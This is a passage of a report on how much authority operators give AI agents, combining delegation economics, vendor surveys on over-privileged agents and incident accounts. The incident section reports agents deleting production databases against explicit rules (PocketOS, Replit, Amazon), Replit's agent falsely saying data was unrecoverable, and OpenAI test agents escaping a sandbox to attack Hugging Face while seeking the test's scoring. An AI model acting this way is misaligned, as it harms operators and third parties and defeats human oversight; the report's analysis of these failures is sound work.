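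Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement between approving everything and approving nothing, which they call *contingent delegation*. The subordinate acts without asking, and the manager can stop or reverse the action later at some expense, but does so only when leaving it alone would cause a larger loss. The shop could let its agent change delivery dates this way, since a clerk can change them back. The arrangement suits refunds less well, because the money may be gone, and it doesn't work for a leaked address, because the leak can't be undone.

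They agree with the rule about which decisions to hand over. A manager should delegate decisions that matter little to her and those where she can trust the subordinate. They add that a manager monitors a human subordinate more closely when a decision matters more, which discourages the subordinate from doing the research. An AI agent's effort does not fall when someone watches it, so a larger possible loss is a clearer reason to keep control over an agent than over an employee.

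### Dividing decisions between people and AI

The clerk who works beside the agent does respond to incentives. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Aghion and Tirole's model to this case. An organisation has an employee and an AI system, and gives one of them the final decision. The AI learns the best choice for the organisation with probability *E*, at no extra cost. The employee has a probability *e*, which depends on effort, of learning what each choice is worth. The employee's preferred choice gives the organisation only a fraction *α* of the best result. Whichever of the two doesn't make the final decision tells the other what it knows.

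When the AI decides, the employee's work matters only when the AI has learned nothing, so he does less of it. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel". The more often the AI knows the answer, the less the employee investigates. The organisation must therefore weigh the AI's better choices against the employee's lost effort. If *E* is at least as large as *α*, the AI should always decide. If *E* is smaller, the best choice depends on how sharply the employee's effort falls.

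The employee's lost effort can outweigh the AI's contribution even when the AI is fairly good. In a simple version of the model, an employee without an AI always learns the facts, while an employee whose AI decides learns them with probability 1 − *E*, where *E* is the probability that the AI knows the best decision. Suppose the best decision on a complaint is worth $10 to the shop and the clerk's preferred decision is worth $9. Working alone, the clerk earns the shop $9 per complaint. If the shop lets an AI decide and the AI knows the best decision 80% of the time, the AI contributes an average of $8. The clerk then investigates only a fifth of the time, and his findings matter only in the fifth of cases where the AI doesn't know the best decision, so he adds an average of 36 cents. The total is $8.36, less than the $9 the clerk earned alone. The shop gains from letting the AI decide only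 if the AI knows the best decision more than about 89% of the time.

Athey and colleagues conclude that in cases like this an organisation may prefer an "unreliable" AI, one less reliable than the best available, because its employees will stay alert. It may even prefer an "antagonistic" AI, one biased towards choices the employees dislike, so that they work to avoid its recommendations. The researchers recommend replacing the person when the AI is good enough. They recommend leaving people in charge and improving the AI when it is weak but has little effect on how hard people work.

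Few shops would choose a worse refund agent because of this calculation. It leaves out the clerk's wages, which are much of what a shop hopes to save. It also assumes that the AI either knows the best choice or recommends nothing, so it never confidently pays the wrong customer. Athey and colleagues relax that assumption when they discuss bias, but nobody outside the organisation loses money in any version. The effect on the clerk does carry over. If the shop narrows its agent's authority by requiring a clerk's approval, the clerk will check less as the agent improves, and the approval step will prevent a smaller share of the remaining errors.

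### Who expects operators to keep authority bounded

Some writers expect organisations to prefer bounded authority because it produces better work. In 2023 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, described an *open agency model*, which he contrasts with a single agent that makes and carries out its own plans. In an open agency, several AI models propose plans, others criticise them, and people choose among them with AI advice. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan as tasks, each with a schedule, a budget and someone to account to. Other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler wants to divide the work, so the same powerful model could fill every AI role.

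He argues that big projects already have this structure. Building a factory or developing a drug takes many skills over a long time, and merging the planning, deciding, doing and auditing into "a single opaque process" would have serious drawbacks and would only seem simpler. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he compares this to how human institutions reach the Moon without any one person understanding everything. He writes that the structure emerges when a task's stakes and complexity make organisation valuable.

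This argument concerns what works for large projects, and Drexler presents the later essay as conditional analysis rather than prediction. He also concedes that a single agent may work efficiently and without problems on a narrow task. Handling a refund is such a task, so his model gives the shop little reason to split the work among several agents, though it does support giving the agent a budget and an end date. The Effective Altruism Forum's automatically generated summary of *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists when people might still want agents among the questions he leaves underexplored. For an operator, the answer could depend on who bears the losses, since an organisation that bears little of the loss from an opaque agent may find the gains in simplicity reason enough to use it.

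Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely more directly on business incentives. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they predict that controlling AI will make up more and more of people's work, mainly because of market forces. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they write. They list least privilege as a method of control, along with audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

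Read alone, that sentence overstates their confidence in the market. They call handing over larger tasks from end to end an "ever-present temptation", though they expect the added risk to act as a check. They also doubt that companies can have a person approve every action. This removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the company loses business to a less safe competitor. They want regulation to fill the gaps where market forces are too weak.

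Narayanan and Kapoor's account of those gaps amounts to an argument about *s*. They observe that companies in many industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, have competed by cutting safety, and they attribute this to companies' ability to push the costs onto others. They argue that this competition stops once regulation makes the companies bear those costs. "Business sense" therefore gives the shop a reason to prevent false refunds, which it pays for itself, but to prevent customers' losses only as far as it has to pay for them or loses trade because of them.

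They support their claim that safety is good for business by comparing four self-driving car companies. Waymo, which they describe as having a strong safety culture, led the market, while Cruise was closing and Uber had sold its self-driving unit. They believe safety was a cause of these results. Four companies are a small sample, and regulators could revoke a company's licence after a visible crash, as happened to Cruise. A shop needs no such licence to run an agent, and if the agent exposes customers' records, those customers may never learn how a thief got their details.

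Better agents will also weaken the argument that carelessness is bad for business. As an agent makes fewer serious errors, narrowing its permissions prevents fewer losses and *d* falls. In the example, a shop that bears every loss stops narrowing once *d* is below 0.008, because the saving is then less than $40,000. If the agent has become that much safer, the wider grant is reasonable. But the share of tickets it settles correctly doesn't establish this, because an agent could get 99% of tickets right and still occasionally do something very expensive in the remaining 1%. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper proposing that developers measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged.

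### Can full liability make an operator too cautious?

A shop that bears every loss may narrow its agent's authority too far if other people share the benefits of the wide grant. Suppose quick refunds are worth $80,000 a year to the customers who get them, and none of that comes back to the shop as extra trade. Narrowing the grant would then cost $120,000 in all, $40,000 to the shop and $80,000 to the customers, and prevent $100,000 of expected losses. The shop and its customers together would be $20,000 better off with the wide grant, but the shop narrows it because it weighs the $100,000 against only its own $40,000.

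Reducing *s* below 0.25 would make this shop keep the wide grant, but it would also make other shops keep wide grants that do more harm than good. Competition may help, since customers who value quick refunds will buy from shops that provide them, so the delays would cost the slower shop money.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, study a related conflict over who decides whether a user's AI agent may operate the user's account on an online platform. In their model, a platform with a veto can protect its systems and other users, but users and agent companies invest less because the platform may shut them out later. If users decide, investment recovers, but agent companies spend too little on safety because they do not bear all the risks to other people. Zhang and Xu favour requiring the platform to admit agents that meet a verifiable standard and letting it refuse the rest. Their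 simulations use illustrative values, so they show that over-restriction is possible but not how common it is.

Inside a company, fear of blame can have the same effect as liability. An administrator may be blamed if a permission she granted leads to a leak, but nobody asks her about the complaints that were delayed because she refused one. *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (Schneier 2009) reports that the management researcher Eric Johnson looked for ways to control employees' access without making people too risk-averse. Under his approach, employees can easily raise their own access when they need it, and the company audits what they did with it and penalises misuse. Intel, for example, gave violators "speeding tickets".

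*Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (Zhao and Johnson, 2010) presents a game-theoretic model in which the right mix of audits and incentives aligns employees' self-interest with the company's profit. A fine does not deter an AI agent, but a shop could let the agent request a second order, log the request, and hold the employee who set the task responsible for any misuse.

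Johnson's own evidence suggests that companies gave employees too much access more often than too little. He estimated that between 50% and 90% of employees in large organisations had more access than they should have, and companies almost never took access away once they had granted it. That was before AI agents, and few of those companies can have borne all the losses their employees' access might cause, so the evidence doesn't show how much access companies would grant if they bore every loss.

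### What has to be true for the argument to work

Responsibility limits an agent's authority only if the operator bears the losses, can estimate them, and can narrow that authority cheaply enough.

Legal responsibility satisfies the first condition only if the responsible party actually pays. Contracts, insurance and unfiled claims can reduce the shop's share of the loss. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis writes in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* that managers "delegate execution, not accountability". That is sound advice about who should answer for the work, but a company can be accountable in that sense and still pay for only a tenth of the harm.

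Losses are harder to estimate than the figures above suggest. A shop with the wide grant has an 86% chance of going five years without a serious loss if the yearly chance of one is 3%, and a 95% chance if it is 1%. Five years without a serious loss are therefore very weak evidence about which figure is right. If its engineers underestimate *d* at 0.005, the apparent saving falls to $25,000 and the shop keeps the wide grant, even though it would pay for every loss.

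*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that an organisation optimise how much authority it delegates, and adjust that amount as the quality of the information changes. It would base the amount mainly on externally checked evidence rather than on the AI system's own statements of confidence. The shop could test its agent on a thousand invented complaints, some written to trick it, before relying on its record with real ones. Spinellis would also not delegate some tasks at all, including those where the manager cannot judge the result or where failures cannot be caught and corrected in time. That advice is useful when *d* is a guess, because the shop can often tell that a loss would be irreversible before it can say how likely the loss is.

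The argument can still fail if narrowing the grant costs too much, even when the other two conditions hold. If the order system cannot restrict access to one ticket and the shop has to build that control itself, *c* might rise to $120,000 a year. A shop that bore every loss and estimated each one correctly would then keep the wide grant.

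## How much access do agents have in practice?

About a third of large companies say they limit a new AI agent to the access its task requires, according to a survey published in August 2026. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells security software for AI agents. The respondents' organisations had at least 1,000 employees and were using agents or considering them.

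### What companies report

In the EMA survey, 94% of respondents were confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed (48.5% "very" and 45.5% "somewhat" confident). EMA also asked how their organisations give agents access, and SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports the answers:

| How the organisation gives agents access | Share of respondents |
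|---|---|
| Least privilege, limited to the agent's task | 32.7% |
| Broad standing access, reviewed periodically | 38.1% |
| Broad access, rarely or never reviewed | 7.9% |
| All the permissions of whoever deployed the agent | Nearly 11% |
| No consistent process | Almost 9% |

At least 61% of the sample must have been confident without reporting least privilege. Some of those people may have been right, because a job can require broad access. But many could not easily have checked, since TechInformed reports that 47% had no automated central inventory of their agents. Randolph Barr, Cequence's security chief, thinks the confidence usually reflects compliance, with managers assuming that the company is secure because employees follow a policy when they create an agent.

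In the same survey, 65% of respondents said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. For 29% this had a measurable impact, and 36% caught it before it did. TechInformed's account shows that both figures are shares of all respondents, since just over a third knew of no such action. SecureWorld instead presents them as shares of the 65%, which would mean only about 19% of the companies suffered an impact. EMA did not break the impacts down by severity, so they could range from a leaked database to a brief interruption.

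An agent can also go beyond its task without having more permissions than it needs. For example, a shop could reasonably answer yes to EMA's question if its refund agent promised a customer the wrong return period.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 for *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026). Aembit, which sells access management for software, sponsored the report. Respondents could give several answers when asked which identity an agent uses when it acts. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 43% used a shared or generic service account, 36% gave the agent its own identity and 31% let it work under a human user's identity. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026) reports that only 18% based an agent's access on the agent's own permissions. More often,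 access depended on preset rules, a shared account or the permissions of the person making the request.

Nearly three-quarters of those respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary, yet 57% were moderately or highly confident that their own organisation's agents had appropriate access. At least about 30% of respondents must have held both views, perhaps because they think the problem is mostly in other companies.

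Okta, which sells identity management, surveyed 306 security chiefs and other security executives for its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), with data finalised in June. Only 47% were confident that they could identify all their agents, 46% that they could centrally control what agents access, and 45% that they could authorise an agent's individual actions. 81% were concerned about excessive access. In 21% of organisations, agents used shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions, and another 20% left access decisions to whichever team had deployed the agent.

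Confidence is much lower in Okta's survey than in EMA's, partly because the questions differ. EMA asked whether agents had too much access, while Okta asked whether the respondent could find and control them. Someone can be "somewhat confident" that agents don't have too much access without having the tools to check. The samples differ too. A third of Okta's respondents were in the United Kingdom and a quarter in Japan, whereas 71% of EMA's worked for organisations with headquarters in North America.

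### Permissions that people never use

Companies' records of user activity measure excess access more directly, although most of them cover people rather than agents. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million users who held 3.6 billion permissions in business applications, an average of 1,500 each. Over 90 days, they used less than 4% of those permissions. Oso also reports that 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data. These figures matter for agents because many companies let an agent work with an employee's permissions.

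Oso, which sells software for controlling agents' permissions, did the research with Cyera, another security company. The data appear to come from Oso's own customers, who may not be typical. SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* adds that users who took any action used 17% of their permissions. If active and inactive users held similar numbers of permissions, roughly three-quarters of the accounts did nothing during the 90 days. Dormant accounts are poor evidence of how much access a working employee needs, though an intruder could still use them.

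An unused permission may also be necessary. An accountant may close the books once a year, and an engineer may restore a backup only after something fails. Neither permission would show up as used in most 90-day periods, but a company that removed them could be unable to do these tasks when it needed to.

Oso's method can also understate excess access. It defines a permission as a type of action on a type of record, so a user who can open 500 sales records and opens only one is counted as having used 100% of that permission. If the shop's refund agent used each of its permissions once in 90 days, Oso's measure would show no unused permissions, even though the agent could refund thousands of orders that nobody had complained about.

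People often do not know what permissions they have, while an agent may try any tool it finds. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test of 11 AI agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. An agent working under an employee's login may therefore use permissions that she has ignored for years.

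### Automated scripts on GitHub

Parkinson and colleagues also cite a much larger figure: 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code, and a *workflow* is a set of automated steps that can, for example, test each proposed change. Like agents, workflows act without a person present, but they follow fixed instructions.

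In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (2022), Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues checked whether workflow files from 213,854 projects contained a setting that controls the workflow's permissions. Only about 900 files, or 0.2%, did. At the time, GitHub by default let any workflow without that setting change the project's code, so Koishybayev and colleagues counted the other 99.8% as overprivileged.

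They assumed that workflows did not need to change code, because testing and publishing software generally should not require it, but they did not check this for each workflow. The assumption is doubtful for their sample, because they found projects by looking for events created by GitHub's automation account, which favoured projects whose workflows modify something. The 99.8% is good evidence that almost nobody changed the default setting, but it does not measure how many workflows had more permissions than they needed.

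*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) came closer to measuring that. It compared permissions with needs in 12,915 jobs from 500 workflows in popular projects, where a job is a group of steps within a workflow, and classed 46.3% of the jobs as overprivileged. In one example, a job checks the formatting of text in a proposed change. One step lists the changed files, and a later step posts comments on the proposal. Only the later step needs write permission, but GitHub grants permissions to the whole job, so the step that lists files could also approve the proposal. This problem would remain even if the project owner declared only the permissions the job needed.

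*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of workflows declare no permissions. These workflows get the project's default permissions, which may include write access. The fall from 99.8% to 46.3% does not show that owners have become more careful, because the studies used different samples and measured different things.

A researcher can work out what access a workflow needs by reading its steps. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a researcher has to pick a particular task before comparing the access the agent needs with the access it has. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding agent asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project. It needs two read-only tools. If its user logs it in with a common type of access token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, for every project the user can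 reach.

### What developers allow a coding agent to do

Counts of the permissions that deployed agents hold are much rarer than surveys. UpGuard (2026), a security company, published such a count in January for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which works on a programmer's own computer. A settings file lists the commands that Claude Code may run without asking, those that require confirmation and those it may never run. UpGuard collected 18,470 of these files from public GitHub projects.

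It found that 22.2% of the files let the agent delete files without asking, and 19.7% let it send code changes to GitHub without asking. In 29% of the files, the agent could use `find` without asking. This command searches for files but can also run any other command on the files it finds, so a programmer who allows `find` also lets the agent delete files, even if she never allowed deletion itself. Only 1.1% of the files prohibited anything.

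UpGuard's count shows what programmers allowed, whether or not they knew it, so it avoids the main weakness of a survey. But programmers normally keep these files private, and those who publish them may be less careful than others. Many of the projects may also be hobbies, which makes the count weak evidence about large companies. An agent can still ask to take an action that no rule allows, so the file mainly records what it can do without approval. The file does not show whether the programmer needed the agent to delete files, or whether other software confined the agent to a copy of the project where it could do no harm.

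### The limits of vendor surveys

Cequence, Aembit and Okta all sell products that limit or monitor access, so each benefits if readers conclude that agents have too much access. A sponsor can encourage that conclusion through its choice of questions and headlines, without falsifying any numbers. Cequence Security's press release, *New Cequence & EMA Research*, describes all the companies without least privilege as running agents on "broad standing permissions". In EMA's breakdown, only 46% of respondents fit that description. Most of the others gave agents their deployer's permissions or had no consistent process, which may be no safer but needs a different remedy.

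News coverage can add further errors. The headline of Alger (2026), *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*, misreports a third of organisations as a third of agents. EMA did not count agents, so a company with five agents had the same weight in its results as one with 500.

Respondents also had to judge for themselves what least privilege means. Suppose a shop lets its refund agent open all 20,000 of the month's orders. One security chief might call this least privilege because a complaint could concern any order, while another might call it broad access because each complaint concerns only one. Nearly 40% of EMA's respondents had more than 20 agents, so many had to choose one answer to cover very different levels of access. Some managers probably claimed least privilege without having it, because they know it is the approved answer. If so, the true share would be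 below a third.

Even if EMA's 202 respondents were a random sample of large companies, chance alone could move its 33% figure by six or seven points in either direction. The surveys use different samples and questions, but in each one at least a substantial minority of respondents report broad or borrowed access. They are therefore better evidence that such access is common than of exactly how common it is. None of them measures how much harm the access could do. "Broad standing access" could mean permission to read every product description or to withdraw all the money in the company's bank account.

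### Does wide access cause incidents?

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), commissioned by the security vendor Zenity, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Teleport (2026), which sells access controls, reports an association between wide access and incidents. Among organisations with over-privileged AI systems, 76% had experienced an incident, against 17% of those that limited AI to the privileges its task needed. These figures come from Teleport-commissioned interviews with 205 security and infrastructure leaders in December 2025.

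*2026 Research*, Teleport's own summary (Pitts, 2026), concludes that least privilege "decreases incident rates by 4.5x". The survey cannot establish that, because it compares different companies at one moment. Companies with complicated agents may grant more access and also have more incidents for other reasons. Suppose 100 companies with complicated agents each have a 60% chance of an incident, and 100 with simple agents each have a 20% chance, whatever access they grant. Suppose also that 80 of the companies with complicated agents and 20 of those with simple ones grant wide access. Then 52% of the companies with wide access would have an incident, against 28% of the rest, even though narrowing access would prevent none of the incidents.

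Teleport's results hint at this. Companies that were confident in their use of AI had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the others, and Pitts suggests that confident companies are more likely to have deployed complex agents. But differences in complexity would have to be much larger than in the example to produce the whole gap between 76% and 17%, so wide access may well explain part of it.

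The definitions are also loose. Of all respondents, 35% reported a confirmed incident and 24% only suspected one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that Teleport's "AI in infrastructure" included chat tools for engineers and automated compliance work as well as agents. Incidents could also lead companies to report excessive access, since a company may discover that its AI had too much access only when it investigates an incident. A manager who already worries about access may be quicker to suspect AI when something breaks.

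If the two groups included every company surveyed, the overall incident rate of 59% implies that about 146 companies had over-privileged AI and 59 did not. The 17% incident rate in the smaller group therefore represents only about ten companies. The larger group would be 71% of the sample, almost the same as the 70% who said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get. Teleport may have used that answer to sort the companies. If so, some of the AI systems it counted as over-privileged may have needed their access, because a system doing several people's work could need more access than any one of them.

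To learn how many incidents narrower permissions prevent, a researcher would have to follow companies before and after they narrowed permissions and compare them with similar companies that changed nothing.

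## What has gone wrong when agents had more access than their task needed?

Unlike a survey, an account of a single incident can connect a loss to a particular permission. Most such accounts come from people who lost data or companies whose products failed, and both have reasons to blame someone else.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

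Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine job in the *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing changes. When it found that some login details did not match, it chose to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the storage that holds a database. To do so, it needed access to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the company's systems. It searched for an *API token*, a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

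The agent assumed that the volume belonged only to the staging environment, but it held the live data. A single request deleted the volume in nine seconds, without any confirmation, along with the backups that Railway kept on it.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, but Railway accepted it for every operation on the account. Crane writes that he would never have stored it if he had known this. Nobody gave the agent the token, but the company had left it in a file the agent could read. Because the agent could also send commands over the internet without asking, it was able to use the token to delete the database.

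Crane had complained that every Railway token gave full control. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or for one environment within it, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

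Both men have a point. The project tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act, while Crane wanted a token that also limited what it could do there. A token confined to staging could not have touched the live data. But if the web addresses belonged to the live service, the token had to work in the live environment and might still have been able to delete the volume. A token that could only edit web addresses would have prevented the deletion in either case. Abdelwahab mentions such narrow permissions only for outside apps acting with a user's consent.

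PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules. When Crane later asked it why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands unless asked. The model composed that answer after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. But the deletion strongly suggests that written rules are not a reliable limit. Crane calls them "advisory, not enforcing", and wants cloud companies to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself.

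On Saturday morning drivers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. PocketOS itself lost staff time and suffered damage to its reputation, while the rental firms suffered a third-party loss. Crane says he contacted lawyers but doesn't say whether he compensated anyone.

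Railway later recovered the missing data, as both Crane and Railway confirmed (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster.

PocketOS could not have counted on this. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that deletions through this route were immediate and permanent. The off-site copies do not cover every accident either. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a command inside the database asked for the same help as PocketOS. The reply was that Railway keeps safeguards for deleting a whole volume, and that the customer's case was very different.

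Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions made by this route, as it already had for deletions from its website. An agent with a broad token is no less likely to order a deletion by mistake, but the owner now has two days to cancel it.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with a coding agent from Replit, NDTV reports. The agent deleted the live database during a *code freeze*, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying it had violated explicit instructions.

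Replit's agent was supposed to be developing the application, but it could also change the live data. It had this excess permission because of the product's design, which did not yet automatically separate the development and live databases. Lemkin, the operator, had told the agent not to change the system, but it still had the access to do so.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". According to Fortune (2025), Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its tools for restoring earlier versions, and developing a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separating the databases would have prevented this deletion even if the agent had still ignored the freeze.

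Lemkin's loss was smaller than it first appeared. The agent told him that Replit's *rollback* function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the database. In a later post, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data he could still recover. Operators therefore need a way to check the damage without relying on the agent that caused it.

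Masad promised Lemkin a refund, and Replit had to make urgent repairs and deal with the bad publicity. The developer therefore bore part of a loss that fell first on its customer.

### The Amazon outage

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. The resulting 13-hour interruption affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS.

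Amazon employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

In a published reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. An engineer with those permissions could have deleted the environment, but she would first have had to decide that deleting a live system was a sensible repair. Here the agent made that decision. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and a colleague's review probably would have too.

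Amazon therefore disputes the AI's part in the outage but not that the access was too broad. Amazon bore most of the loss, which was small. The outage affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the outage. The company still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon told the newspaper that user error had caused both incidents and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the disruption affected only systems outside AWS.

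Amazon's retail business then had a run of outages. A briefing note for a March 2026 meeting of its engineers listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. It said its systems had let an engineering team's mistake affect more than it should have. This explanation, like the one for December, concerns how much damage a mistake could do.

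### OpenAI's agents in other organisations' systems

In the Replit and Amazon cases, the agents damaged their operators' systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, and Hugging Face had no part in the test.

The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Their task did not require access to any outside company's systems.

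OpenAI meant to confine the agents to a test environment, but they got out and reached the internet. It had not knowingly given them permission to enter Hugging Face, so this was not a simple case of excess permission. Narrower permissions on paper would have changed nothing unless OpenAI's systems enforced them. Critics focus on choices that OpenAI did make. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* describes allegations that OpenAI switched off filters that restrict harmful hacking and then supervised the agents too loosely.

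Earlier, in June, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics, according to California's complaint against the company. Detrow and Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, report the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count alone is a weak measure of harm, since it could include agents that an engineer stopped within seconds. OpenAI says it has not identified any other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

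The problem was not confined to OpenAI. Business Today reports that Anthropic and Google later disclosed unauthorised access during their own security tests.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The first suit over the Hugging Face attack came from a nonprofit rather than Hugging Face. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST filed in San Francisco Superior Court and alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law by knowingly entering Hugging Face's systems, or causing its agents to enter them, without permission. LASST also relies on the state's new rule that a defendant cannot blame an AI system's autonomy. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without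 merit".

LASST still has to show what OpenAI knew, because the new rule leaves the word "knowingly" in the computer-crime law. It must also show that it has the right to sue. Business Today reports that LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and argues that it spent staff time and money responding to the incident. LASST accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", which amounts to saying that *s* was too low.

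A win for LASST would not directly change that share. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law can obtain court orders and the return of money, but not damages. LASST wants an order to stop OpenAI's agents hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Such an order could make OpenAI more careful, but Hugging Face would receive no compensation.

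Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, before the attack, names several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. It alleges harm to children and help with acts of violence, as WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) explains. On 28 September, Uthmeier cited the Australian and Hugging Face incidents in asking for a temporary injunction before trial.

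Most of the orders Uthmeier wants concern ChatGPT and its younger users, but one listed in WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* would affect the testing of agents by banning the development of new models without independent safeguards and approval. He argues that Florida only has to show it is likely to win, not that waiting for trial would cause irreparable harm.

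Two more suits followed in November. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 12 November nonprofits asked a California court to freeze advanced AI development at OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies. Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it tested its technology without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety, according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (Khaleej Times, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

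None of these cases appears to have produced a judgment by 17 November 2026. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that California's suit could lead a judge to order better monitoring of agents, or could reveal more about what happened. A settlement might prevent both. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack.

### Comparing own and third-party losses

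The incidents differ in who controlled the agent's access and who suffered when it went wrong.

| Incident | Who controlled the access | Who bore the loss | What would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | PocketOS, within the choices Railway offered | PocketOS and its customers | A token that could only edit web addresses |
| Replit | Mainly Replit | Lemkin, with a refund from Replit | Separate development and live databases |
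| Amazon | Amazon | Mostly Amazon | Narrower permissions or a second person's approval |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face, while OpenAI faces lawsuits | A test environment that the agents could not leave |

The fact that other people may pay for the losses does not seem to fully explain why operators grant wide access, because PocketOS and Amazon granted it even though much of the loss would be their own. PocketOS stood to lose the data its whole business depended on. Suppose Crane had valued that loss at $100,000 and could have arranged a narrower token for $100 of his time. The narrower token would have been worth it if it reduced the yearly chance of the loss by more than 0.1 percentage points.

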